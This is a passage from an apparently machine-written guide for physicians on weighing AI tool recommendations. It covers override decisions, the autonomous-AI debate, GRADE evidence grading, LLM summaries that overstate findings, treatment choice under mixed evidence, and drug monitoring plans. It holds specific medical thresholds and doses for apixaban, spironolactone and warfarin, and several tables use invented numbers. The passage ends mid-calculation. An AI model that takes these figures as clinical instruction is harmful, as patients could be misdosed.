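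When the tool and the physician tend to make the same errors, their agreement is less reassuring, but there is more reason to side with the more accurate of the two when they disagree. Suppose the tool is right on 90 questions in 100 and the physician on 80, and both are wrong on 6, instead of the 2 expected if their errors were independent. They then disagree on only 18 questions, and the tool is right on 14 of these, or 78% instead of 69%.

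Accuracy can vary a great deal within one product. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic. An AI system questioned each patient in a chat, then suggested a diagnosis and a plan, and a physician saw the patient by video and decided. Experienced physicians later rated both. They rated the AI's recommendation higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician's decision higher in 11.3%, with large differences between types of complaint:

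| Symptoms | AI rated higher | Physician rated higher | AI's share of the unequal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 40.8% | 9.2% | 82% |
| Respiratory | 15.9% | 11.7% | 58% |
| Vaginal | 14.4% | 14.4% | 50% |

The last row covers only about 32 visits, so its even split could easily be due to chance. The raters' reasons are more useful to a physician than the percentages. The AI did better mainly because physicians left out tests, departed from guidelines or failed to refer patients for care in person. Physicians did better when the patient's story changed during the visit, when the AI recommended an unnecessary emergency department visit, or when the video showed something that had not come up in the chat. A physician therefore has a better case for disagreeing with a tool because of something she has just seen or heard than out of habit.

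The ratings may favour the AI somewhat. The raters knew which recommendations came from it, and employees of K Health, which makes the system and funded the study, helped run the rating. The study also left out 133 visits in which the system withheld its advice because its confidence about the need for emergency care was low.

Physicians can't easily tell from their past disagreements with an AI which of them tends to be right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports on later scans of patients for whom a radiologist and an AI had disagreed about a blood clot in the lung. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding of a clot, radiologist and AI agreed that there was one on 30.8% of later scans. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't detect, they agreed that there was none on 54.2% of later scans. But clots dissolve and new ones form, so a later scan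 doesn't establish who was right about the original scan.

A colleague can help settle a disagreement with the AI, as long as she gives her opinion before hearing the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two arrangements across ten datasets. In one, people saw the AI's answer and could change their own. In the other, a person and the AI answered independently, and a second person broke the tie when they disagreed. The second arrangement was more accurate. The AI was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements. People who saw its correct answer adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas independent tiebreakers tended to confirm it. Tiebreaking is less effective when the AI is wrong, because people working independently often made the same mistakes as the AI.

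Clinicians should sometimes act on the less probable answer, because one mistake can be much worse than the other. Suppose a tool advises that a patient with chest pain can go home, the physician wants to send him to the emergency department, and the tool is right in 69% of such disagreements. If sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, she should send him whenever the probability that he needs to go is above 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2%. Here that probability is 31%, so she should send him even though the tool is probably right.

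### The dispute over deferring to better systems

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect that once AI is consistently better than physicians, physicians who try to correct its answers will make them worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is the chief executive of the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI.

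The essay's first explanation is that people tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Its second is that physicians who rely on AI may lose skill, as the Polish endoscopists perhaps did.

Much of the evidence in the essay compares AI with physicians working alone. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In another, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. These results can't show that a physician makes a good system worse, because no physician in either study worked with the AI.

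That claim needs a comparison of all three: physicians, AI, and physicians with AI. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight recent studies. Three of them, including the 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, give all three scores:

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 50 physicians (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
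| Correct diagnosis among the top ten, 20 physicians (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Management decisions, 92 physicians (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

In the two studies of diagnosis, physicians with AI scored well below the AI alone. In the study of management, which comes closest to a prescribing question, physicians with AI scored less than a point below the AI alone. The essay's claim therefore has better support for diagnosis than for treatment.

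All three studies used written cases, which is the critics' main objection. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, responded that several of the cited studies were unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the thesis. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often do better when someone has already assembled the relevant facts, and that doctors may then sometimes get in the way, but he doubts that such cases make up enough of what physicians do. Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, also includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler.

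Their reply relies on the urgent care study, in which the AI gathered the facts from real patients itself, so it does answer the objection about prepared cases. Physicians had access to the AI's advice and still received lower ratings than the AI. But this is poor evidence that physicians made the advice worse, because they had to scroll down to see it, and Zeltzer and colleagues don't know how many did. The system was also a set of specialised classifiers with added rules, so we can infer little about LLMs from the result.

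In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that most of these studies measure steps in care, such as following a guideline, and that improving a step doesn't always help the patient. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to claims that physicians improve on AI. Nobody has yet compared patient outcomes under AI alone, physicians alone and both together.

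*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere. MIT Sloan reports that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance where people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it where the AI alone was better. The review first appeared in May 2024, before the current generation of reasoning models. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such experiments often give people little chance to learn when the AI is wrong, so the results may underestimate what an experienced user could achieve.

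The pattern arises because, as shown earlier, a physician improves on a more accurate tool only if more than half of her overrides are right. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be best to assign most of the X-ray cases in their experiment to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. They also found that many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined their own reading with the AI's.

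Emanuel and his co-authors are probably right that physicians will override good systems too often in some tasks, but this doesn't mean physicians should defer in general. The same *Nature Medicine* supplement describes a test of 31 LLMs on real requests for specialist advice. In up to 22.2% of cases, the recommendations had the potential to cause severe harm. Performance on that test was only moderately related to scores on medical knowledge benchmarks, so a tool's high benchmark score is a weak reason for a physician to give up a specific objection about a patient.

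### Combining reliability and the cost of error

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier models in which people's reliance depends on how likely they think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. The table below uses the same considerations. "High" reliability means that tests on similar patients show the tool to be at least as accurate as the physician alone. If nobody has tested it on such patients, the physician should treat its reliability as low.

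The apixaban answer falls in the bottom right cell. The doctor has already caught one error in it, she knows of no test of the tool on patients like hers, and a wrong decision could do serious harm. She shouldn't start or withhold the drug based on the tool's answer alone.

| | An error would do little harm or show up in time to correct it | An error could do serious or lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
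| **High reliability on this kind of patient** | Follow the recommendation after a quick check. Override it only for a specific reason, such as a fact the tool didn't have. | Confirm the deciding fact in an independent source, then follow the recommendation, unless an error in that direction would be much worse than an error in the other. |
| **Low or unknown reliability** | Treat the recommendation as a suggestion. Keep the original plan unless the tool raises a point that holds up when checked. | Don't act on the recommendation alone. Order a test that could change the decision, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the tool's answer. If neither is possible, choose the option that would do less harm if it proved wrong. |

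## Choosing a treatment when the evidence is mixed

The doctor with the apixaban question has used the drug label to correct the dose, but she may still doubt whether her patient should take the drug. The tool could be wrong about settled medicine, the evidence could be unsettled, or she could lack a fact about the patient. Each problem has a different solution, but the tool's answer sounds equally confident in all three cases.

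### Three doubts and their remedies

The 5 mg dose was a mistake on a settled medical question, because the label specifies which patients need less. The doctor can catch such a mistake by verifying the answer. Once she has done that, she has no reason to hedge by choosing a dose between the right one and the wrong one, which would suit no patient.

Suppose instead that the patient had felt nothing, and that her pacemaker had recorded a few brief episodes of atrial fibrillation. Trials of blood thinners for such episodes have given less clear answers than trials in ordinary atrial fibrillation. Rereading the label or asking a second model can't settle a question that the trials have left open. The remedy is to choose a treatment whose result the patient could accept whichever interpretation of the evidence turns out to be right.

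If the doctor doesn't know whether the patient takes ibuprofen, the doctor can ask her. This is often the easiest of the three remedies, so it usually makes sense to do it first.

A doctor can tell these doubts apart by imagining how a well-read specialist would respond to the question. If the specialist would answer at once, the doctor needs to verify the answer. If the specialist would first ask about the patient, the doctor needs a fact about the patient. If the specialist would say that colleagues disagree even with the full chart, the evidence is unsettled.

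LLMs often fail to draw these distinctions. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on medical questions with ambiguous or insufficient information and found that they stayed highly confident and failed to abstain. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) is more favourable, but its cases all depend on a single diagnostic distinction.

AI summaries can also make an uncertain finding look definite. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three LLMs on summarising or revising clinical documents in which annotators had marked how certain each finding was. With ordinary prompts, all three kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and they turned about two in five of the findings they retained into definite statements. A doctor who works from an AI summary may therefore read "kidney disease" where a colleague wrote "possible kidney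 disease".

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives top marks to an answer that separates established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions, explains where the uncertainty comes from and, where relevant, names a proportionate next step. Generic advice to consult a doctor earns two points out of five. A physician can ask a tool for the kind of answer that earns top marks, but she still has to check whether it has classified the conclusions correctly.

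### How guideline panels grade evidence

More than 100 organisations endorse GRADE, the method that OpenEvidence uses for its quality ratings, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. A guideline panel first specifies the patients, the treatments it is comparing and the outcomes that matter most to patients. It then rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome:

| Certainty | Meaning |
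|---|---|
| High | The panel is very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different from the estimate |

Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and observational evidence starts with a low one. The panel can lower the rating for flaws in the studies, imprecise results, conflicting results, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, or indirectness. Evidence is indirect if the studies enrolled different patients or measured a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Less often, the panel raises the rating, for example because the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

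Suppose three randomized trials show that a drug shrinks a lesion on a scan, but patients care about pain. The panel might lower its certainty rating from high to moderate for indirectness. If the confidence interval runs from a worthwhile benefit to none, the panel might lower the rating again, to low. Panels could reasonably disagree about either step.

The overall certainty rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. If a panel has high certainty that a drug prevents strokes but low certainty about how often it causes brain bleeds, the overall rating is low. A physician who sees a single rating beside an AI answer should therefore find out which outcome it describes. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* calls for a rating of every critical or important outcome.

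A panel also decides how strongly to recommend the treatment. A strong recommendation means that almost all informed patients would choose it, while a weak or conditional one means that their choices would vary. Panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty in the evidence is high or moderate (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 7*). A recommendation can be weak even when the evidence is strong. For example, if good trials show that a drug relieves pain slightly and makes people drowsy, patients may still disagree about whether the relief is worth the drowsiness.

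The verb in a guideline often shows whether a recommendation is strong or conditional. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* on failing lung transplants uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones. If an AI tool changes "we suggest" to "the recommended treatment is", the physician can no longer tell from the wording that her patient has a real choice. She can check the original verb in the guideline.

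### How LLMs overstate study findings

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who the result applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or recommended an action.

One of the original abstracts reported that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group, but omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

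The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the newer models' summaries of them, contained a broad conclusion:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

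Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table tested with both prompts, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nobody knows why. For full-length articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in LLM summaries as in experts' summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians.

These counts probably overstate the danger to patients, because a change of tense is often harmless. A summary is most likely to affect a prescription when it turns a description of a result into a recommendation to act. With a plain request, the four older models did this in at most 3% of summaries.

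Some of the overstatement starts with the researchers. "Spin" is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an LLM to rate the strength of claims in full papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A tool that can read only the abstract may miss doubts the researchers express in the discussion.

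LLMs also seem more easily swayed by spin than people. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models abstracts of 30 cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, each in its original version with spin and in a version without it. In an earlier study, experts rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a ten-point scale when the abstract contained spin. All 22 models' ratings rose by more than that, even those of models that were good at detecting spin when asked. Prompts that drew attention to the spin could reduce the effect, so it is worth asking a tool whether an abstract overstates its main result before asking what the result means for a patient.

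Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, generated 1,800 summaries of 200 trials with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent of the three. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. Linking the models to a database of published research raised an automated faithfulness score by 0.013, which was statistically significant but too small to reassure a prescriber.

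Conflicting studies are harder still. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 LLMs on the studies behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools and appraises medical research. The models chose from five answers: the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it, made no difference, had an uncertain effect, or the data were insufficient. The best model matched the reviewers on 62% of 284 questions. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and tended to choose a more definite answer instead.

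Mistaking an uncertain effect for no difference can change which treatment a physician chooses. If two drugs work equally well, the physician can choose the cheaper one, but if nobody knows whether they do, the cheaper one might be less effective.

Accuracy was also higher when the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 got 92% of questions right when all the studies agreed and 41% when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to judge what each study showed. But accuracy was also lower when the reviewers' GRADE ratings were lower, and no model had produced those ratings. Prompting the models to consider study design and level of evidence did not remove that pattern.

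Asking a model to grade the evidence from memory looks unpromising too. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 openly available models to choose one of four grades for the evidence behind a clinical claim. The typical model was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test was harsh, though, because the models saw only the claim, and about 96% of the reference grades came from an automated quality score for a single trial. The result is a reason not to trust a grade that a small model produces from one sentence, but it is weak evidence about a tool that reads the papers first.

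### Options between prescribing and doing nothing

Some doubt about the evidence may remain after the physician has verified what she can and obtained the missing facts. Her choice among the options then depends on how severe the possible harm is, whether it would reverse when treatment stops, how quickly it would appear, whether anyone could detect it in time, and what the patient would lose by going untreated.

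An **established alternative** is a good choice when it works nearly as well as the newer treatment and has a track record in patients like this one. Familiarity alone isn't enough reason to choose it. Warfarin has a far longer record than apixaban, but it causes bleeding and needs regular blood tests.

A **lower dose** makes sense when benefits and side effects both increase with the dose and the physician can raise it later, as with many blood pressure drugs. It is a poor compromise when the drug fails altogether below a certain dose. Half a dose of an antibiotic may leave the infection untreated, and 2.5 mg of apixaban could leave a 70-year-old man of normal weight with too little protection against stroke.

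A **short delay** is reasonable if the patient is stable and waiting will provide new information. Suppose an untreated patient has a 5% risk of stroke per year. Her risk during a two-day wait for a kidney test is about 1 in 3,650 (0.05 × 2 ÷ 365), compared with about 1 in 40 over a six-month delay. With suspected sepsis, even a few hours may be too long to wait.

In a **time-limited trial**, the patient takes the drug until a stated date and continues only if it has met a stated goal, such as a two-point fall on a ten-point pain scale after four weeks. Without the date, the prescription tends to continue because nobody decides to stop it. The trial works only if the drug's benefit would show within that period, which rules out blood thinners taken to prevent stroke. At a 5% yearly risk, almost 99 in 100 untreated patients would go three months without a stroke, so a patient who does so on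 the drug learns almost nothing about whether it works.

**Treatment with closer monitoring** is suitable when the harm can be detected early, for example when a blood value rises gradually before reaching a dangerous level, provided the physician has decided in advance which result will change the treatment. Monitoring offers little protection against a brain bleed that comes on without warning.

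**Referral** works best when the physician asks a specific question. A pharmacist can often settle a dose or an interaction the same day. A specialist may know which patients the existing trials left out, but can't make up for missing trials. If the appointment is weeks away, the physician still has to choose one of the other options in the meantime.

### Two treatments under two readings of the evidence

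The treatment threshold assumes that the benefit of treating is known, but that benefit is uncertain when studies conflict. In that case, the physician can work out how each treatment would turn out under each interpretation of the evidence.

Suppose a man still has nerve pain months after shingles, and an AI tool recommends a newer drug. Small early trials found that it gave great relief, but a larger one found little. An established drug gives moderate relief. The utilities in this table are invented. They rate the man's next year from 0 to 100, including side effects, and the probabilities of the two readings are invented too:

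| Treatment | Early trials are right (60%) | Larger trial is right (40%) | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer drug | 85 | 55 | 73 | 55 |
| Established drug | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The newer drug has the better average (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 55 = 73), while the established drug has the better worst case. The averages would be equal if the physician gave the early trials a 50% chance of being right, so if she chooses by average, her decision depends on a probability she can only estimate roughly.

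Choosing the drug with the better worst result avoids estimating how likely each trial is to be right. But it would favour the established drug even if the larger trial had only a 1% chance of being right, when that drug would average 70 and the other 84.7. That much caution is easier to defend when the probabilities are little better than guesses and the worst result is death or lasting injury. Here the worst result is a bad year, so the average seems the better guide.

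The patient should supply the ratings, and they can change which drug is better. If the man drives for a living and side effects without relief would keep him from working, he might rate the newer drug's bad outcome at 45 instead of 55. The newer drug's average then falls to 69, and the established drug is better by either rule. Another patient, who can't sleep with even moderate pain, might rate the established drug at 50. The newer drug is then better for him whichever trial is right.

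A treatment shouldn't be chosen only because it scores three points higher on an invented scale. Guyatt advises panels to start with the smallest difference in each outcome that patients consider important. A physician can likewise ask her patient how much less pain would make a new drug worth trying.

In this example, a time-limited trial of the newer drug has a better average result than committing to either treatment. The man takes the newer drug for a month and switches if it hasn't helped. If the early trials are right, he gets 85. If the larger one is right, he averages about 69 for the year, with one month at 55 and eleven at 70. The average across both possibilities is about 79, and the worst result is only a point below that of the established drug. The calculation assumes that a month is long enough to tell whether the drug works and that its side effects wear off when he stops.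 If they don't, he faces the same choice as in the table.

### What to tell the patient

According to BMJ Best Practice, a weak recommendation under GRADE makes shared decision-making essential. The patient can share in the decision only if the physician explains whether she needs to look something up, needs to know more about the patient, or has found that the studies disagree. If she says the studies disagree when she hasn't checked, she presents her own uncertainty as a limit of medical knowledge.

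The clinician should describe the realistic options, including no treatment, and use plain numbers where she has them. A patient learns more from "Three in 100 people like you would have a stroke, instead of five in 100" than from "40% fewer strokes", though both describe the same result. If the numbers are uncertain, she should say so and give a range.

Telling the patient about the AI tool seems right when its answer influenced which treatments the physician offered or favoured, and whenever the patient asks. It matters less when the tool only reminded the physician of a dose that she then confirmed on the label. There are reasonable arguments on both sides. Patients may object to learning later that software shaped a choice they thought was their doctor's. But physicians don't usually announce that they have consulted a textbook, and some patients may take the word "AI" as a guarantee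 or a cause for alarm. Local law or a hospital's own rules may require more disclosure.

If she does mention the tool, she should say what she used it for and what she checked, and make clear that the recommendation is her own. "The AI recommends this" leaves the patient unsure whom to question. For the man with nerve pain, she might say:

> We could use either of two drugs. The older one gives most people some relief. The newer one may work better, but the studies disagree, so I can't promise that. I used an AI tool to search for the research, and I read the main studies myself. I suggest trying the newer drug for a month and switching if your pain hasn't eased. Since you drive, would a month of possible side effects be a problem for you?

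Some patients will reply that a chatbot has already given them the same answer. The physician shouldn't count that as a second opinion, because the chatbot may have drawn on the same optimistic abstracts. It is still worth asking what they typed, since they may have included something they haven't told her.

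## Setting the monitoring plan when the answer is uncertain

Suppose the doctor and her patient settle on apixaban at 2.5 mg twice a day. The dose now matches the label, but the patient may still bleed or her kidney function may get worse. Monitoring lets the doctor correct some problems after treatment starts, if she has already decided what to measure, when to measure it, and how to respond to the result.

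Doctors often leave out most of the monitoring plan. *Structure and Content of Drug Monitoring Advices Included in Discharge Letters* (Morath, Wien and colleagues, 2019) reports on 154 letters from a German university hospital, which contained 66 instructions to monitor a drug. Nearly all named a test, but only 17% covered how to respond to an abnormal result, 6% how often to repeat the test and 5% when to stop.

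### The parts of a plan

The table fills in the nine parts of a full plan for two common situations, one involving spironolactone and the other warfarin. Spironolactone, a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist that doctors prescribe for heart failure, makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. Some antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin, an older blood thinner. Doctors track that effect with the INR (international normalized ratio), which compares the time a patient's blood takes to clot with the normal time.

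The spironolactone schedule, thresholds and advice come from the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service. For warfarin, the day of the first check comes from Medsafe (2015), New Zealand's medicines regulator. The check after the antibiotic ends comes from Queensland Health's *Warfarin drug interactions*. The other warfarin entries and the people named are examples, which a clinic would replace using its own protocol.

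| Part | Spironolactone for heart failure | An antibiotic added to warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Dangerously high potassium, failing kidneys | Serious bleeding |
| Measurement | Potassium and creatinine | INR |
| Baseline | Before the first tablet. Don't start if potassium is above 5.0 mmol/L | The last INR before the antibiotic |
| First check | 1 week | Day 3 |
| Later checks | Monthly for 3 months, every 3 months for a year, then every 6 months | Every few days during the course, then 48 to 72 hours after it ends |
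| Action thresholds | Potassium above 5.5: reduce the dose. Above 6: stop and seek specialist advice | Above the target range: adjust the warfarin. 5.0 or more: same-day advice |
| Who acts | The prescriber or a named deputy | The warfarin clinic |
| End date | None while the patient takes the drug | When the INR is back in range after the antibiotic |
| Safety-net advice | Call about diarrhoea, vomiting or a feverish infection. Avoid ibuprofen and salt substitutes that contain potassium | Call about unusual bleeding. Go to the emergency department after a blow to the head |

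The harm comes first in the monitoring plan because it determines the rest of the plan. *Monitoring in chronic disease* (Glasziou, Irwig and Mant, 2005) gives conditions for monitoring a harm: it should be serious, a simple test should reveal it early, and changing the treatment at that point should improve the outcome. One harm that meets these conditions is the dangerous loss of white blood cells that the antipsychotic clozapine causes in 0.8% of patients. Doctors therefore count those cells every week for the first few months of treatment.

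A treatment can also cause harm by failing to work. If a drug is meant to relieve pain, the plan should include a pain score as well as a blood test for side effects.

The baseline matters because measurements often move back towards normal without any treatment. Glasziou and colleagues cite a study of 99 Dutch patients whose blood pressure seemed high. When researchers measured it again, systolic pressure had fallen by 9 mm Hg on average. A doctor who had prescribed a drug after the first reading would have credited the drug for the fall.

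### Timing the checks

The first check should come after the harm has begun to show in the measurement but before the patient is hurt. Aronson and Ferner (2003), in *Joining the DoTS*, proposed classifying adverse drug reactions partly by their time course, from reactions to the first dose to those that appear long afterwards. *A pharmacist-led framework for antibiotic-associated liver injury*, published in September 2026, applies the same idea to liver tests. For long courses of antibiotics given by drip, it recommends concentrating tests in the opening weeks rather than spacing them evenly, because the risk of a first liver reaction is highest early on.

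Once the patient is stable, the checks can be further apart. Each dose change restarts the short interval, so rapid dose increases require many blood tests. According to Guideline Central's (2026) summary, the European Society of Cardiology's 2026 guideline recommends raising the dose of heart failure drugs at least every one to two weeks, guided by symptoms, vital signs and laboratory findings.

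Official schedules for the same drug differ. SIGN, the Scottish guideline body, asks for checks 1, 4, 8 and 12 weeks after starting spironolactone, then at 6, 9 and 12 months. Alberta Health Services' *ALDO ANTAGONISTS* adds a check on day 3. A summary of the 2022 US guideline, *Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction*, mentions only careful monitoring at the start, then every three to six months. An AI tool could cite any of these accurately, so a correct citation doesn't settle which interval to use. Glasziou and colleagues note that the reasons for the timing of such tests are seldom explicit.

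The warfarin advice conflicts more seriously on whether to adjust the dose before the INR result. Queensland Health instructs clinicians not to "pre-empt a change" and to adjust the warfarin only after the INR result at 48 to 72 hours. Contemporary Clinic's *Antibiotic and Anticoagulation* suggests considering cutting the warfarin dose by 25% to 40% immediately when the antibiotic is metronidazole. It gives three to five days as the expected onset of metronidazole's effect on the INR.

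Cutting the dose in advance leaves the patient with too little protection against clots if the interaction is weak. Waiting is safe only if the patient has the test, so a doctor who doubts the patient will return on day 3 has more reason to cut the dose now. With metronidazole, the INR may be normal on day 3 because it was measured too early to show the interaction, so the doctor needs another result a few days later.

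### Thresholds and normal variation

Action thresholds should cover every possible result. The Specialist Pharmacy Service advises reducing spironolactone when potassium is above 5.5 and below 6 mmol/L, and stopping it when potassium is above 6, which leaves out a result of exactly 6.0. SIGN's version includes that result by advising that the drug be stopped at 6.0 or more.

Potassium also goes up and down in a patient whose treatment hasn't changed, and a laboratory that tests one sample twice will get slightly different numbers. To decide whether two results really differ, the doctor needs the smallest change that this variation would rarely produce:

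smallest real change = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVp² + CVl²)

CVp is the normal variation within a patient and CVl is the variation in the laboratory, both given as standard deviations in percent of the average. The formula includes √2 because both results vary, and 1.96 so that chance variation alone would exceed the limit about one time in 20.

Assume a CVp of 4.5% and a CVl of 1.5% for potassium. The square root of 4.5² + 1.5² is about 4.74%, and multiplying by √2 and 1.96 gives about 13%. If a patient's baseline is 4.4 mmol/L, the smallest real change is about 0.6 mmol/L. A result of 4.8 a week later could easily be due to chance, while 5.1 probably means the potassium has risen.

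The formula shows whether the level has changed, but not whether the new level is dangerous. A rise from 5.2 to 5.7 is less than 10% and could be chance, but the doctor should still reduce the dose because 5.7 is above the threshold.

Glasziou and colleagues describe a rule that leads to fewer mistakes than a single limit. The doctor acts at once on a result more than three standard deviations from the target. If a result is between two and three standard deviations away, she repeats the test and acts if the second result is also more than two away. In a stable patient whose results follow a bell curve, about one result in 22 falls outside two standard deviations, but two in a row do so only about one time in 500.

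### Who acts, and what the patient should watch for

A threshold protects patients only if someone reads the result. In *Management of patients with heart failure at high risk of hyperkalaemia*, Greene, Sauer and colleagues found that episodes of high potassium were common in an international registry but seldom led to a change in the relevant heart drugs or to a potassium-removing drug. Leaving treatment unchanged may sometimes have been right, since stopping a heart failure drug also has risks. But if the plan names who will read the result and what that person should do, inaction is at least a deliberate choice.

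Often nobody does the test at all. In a study of 10,443 US Medicare patients with heart failure who had just started spironolactone or a similar drug, only about 30% received appropriate extended monitoring, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

Safety-net advice covers the time between checks, and it should be more specific than "come back if you're worried." *The Safety of Ultrasound Contrast Agents in Children* gives a good model. After the scan, staff tell parents, aloud and in writing, to watch for rash, fever, vomiting or difficulty breathing for 24 to 72 hours, and give them a phone number that someone answers day and night.

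For the woman on apixaban, the doctor might say:

> Small bruises are common and you don't need to call about them. If your stools turn black, if a bleed won't stop after ten minutes of pressure, or if you hit your head, go to the emergency department, even if you feel well. If you have vomiting or diarrhoea for more than a day, call us, because your kidneys may clear the drug more slowly. Please don't stop the tablets on your own, because that would leave you unprotected against a stroke.

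Watching for symptoms can't replace a blood test when the harm can develop without them. High potassium often causes no symptoms until it is dangerous. The Specialist Pharmacy Service therefore tells patients on spironolactone which products to avoid, and tells them to report events that could affect their potassium levels or kidney function, such as vomiting.

### What a check catches in 1,000 patients

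The value of a check depends on how many harms it reveals in time and how many false alarms it raises:

harms caught = patients × risk × share of harms still preventable at the check × sensitivity

false alarms = patients who won't have the harm × (1 − specificity)

Medsafe cites an observational study in which 3.2% of patients taking warfarin with an antibiotic reached an INR of 5.0 or more. In 1,000 such patients, that is 32. (A high INR is a warning of bleeding, so most of these patients would not bleed.) The other numbers in this table are invented to show how the day of the check matters:

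| Day of check | High INRs still preventable | Sensitivity on that day | Caught, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 6 |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | 18 |
| 7 | 30% | 95% | 9 |

On day 1, most of the patients whose INR will rise too high still have a normal result. A test on day 7 detects almost all of them, but for most it is too late to prevent the rise. If the INR is tested only once, day 3 is the best day.

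If the specificity is 95%, a single check also raises about 48 false alarms among the 968 other patients. Assuming that errors on the two days are independent, testing on both day 3 and day 7 would catch about 21 of the 32 instead of 18, but about 94 patients would have at least one false alarm. The extra check therefore catches about three more patients and causes false alarms for about 46 more.

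The formula also assumes that every patient has the test. If only 30% did, as in the Medicare study of spironolactone, the day 3 check would catch about 5 high INRs instead of 18. Phoning the patients who missed the test would then do more good than adding a second test.

### How doubt about the AI's answer changes the plan

None of the studies discussed here links how closely to monitor patients to how uncertain an AI answer is. The adjustments below are inferred from general practice, in which clinicians monitor high-risk patients more closely. For example, BNSSG ICB's *Patient Counselling Checklist for Warfarin* (2025), from a local NHS body in England, notes that patients at higher risk of bleeding may need more frequent INR tests. Doubt about an AI answer is a reason to treat the risk as higher than the answer suggests.

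Suppose an AI tool calls the interaction between an antibiotic and warfarin minor, which would mean that 1% of patients reach an INR of 5. The doctor thinks the tool is 70% likely to be right, and that the risk is 6% if it is wrong. Her own estimate of the risk is then:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%

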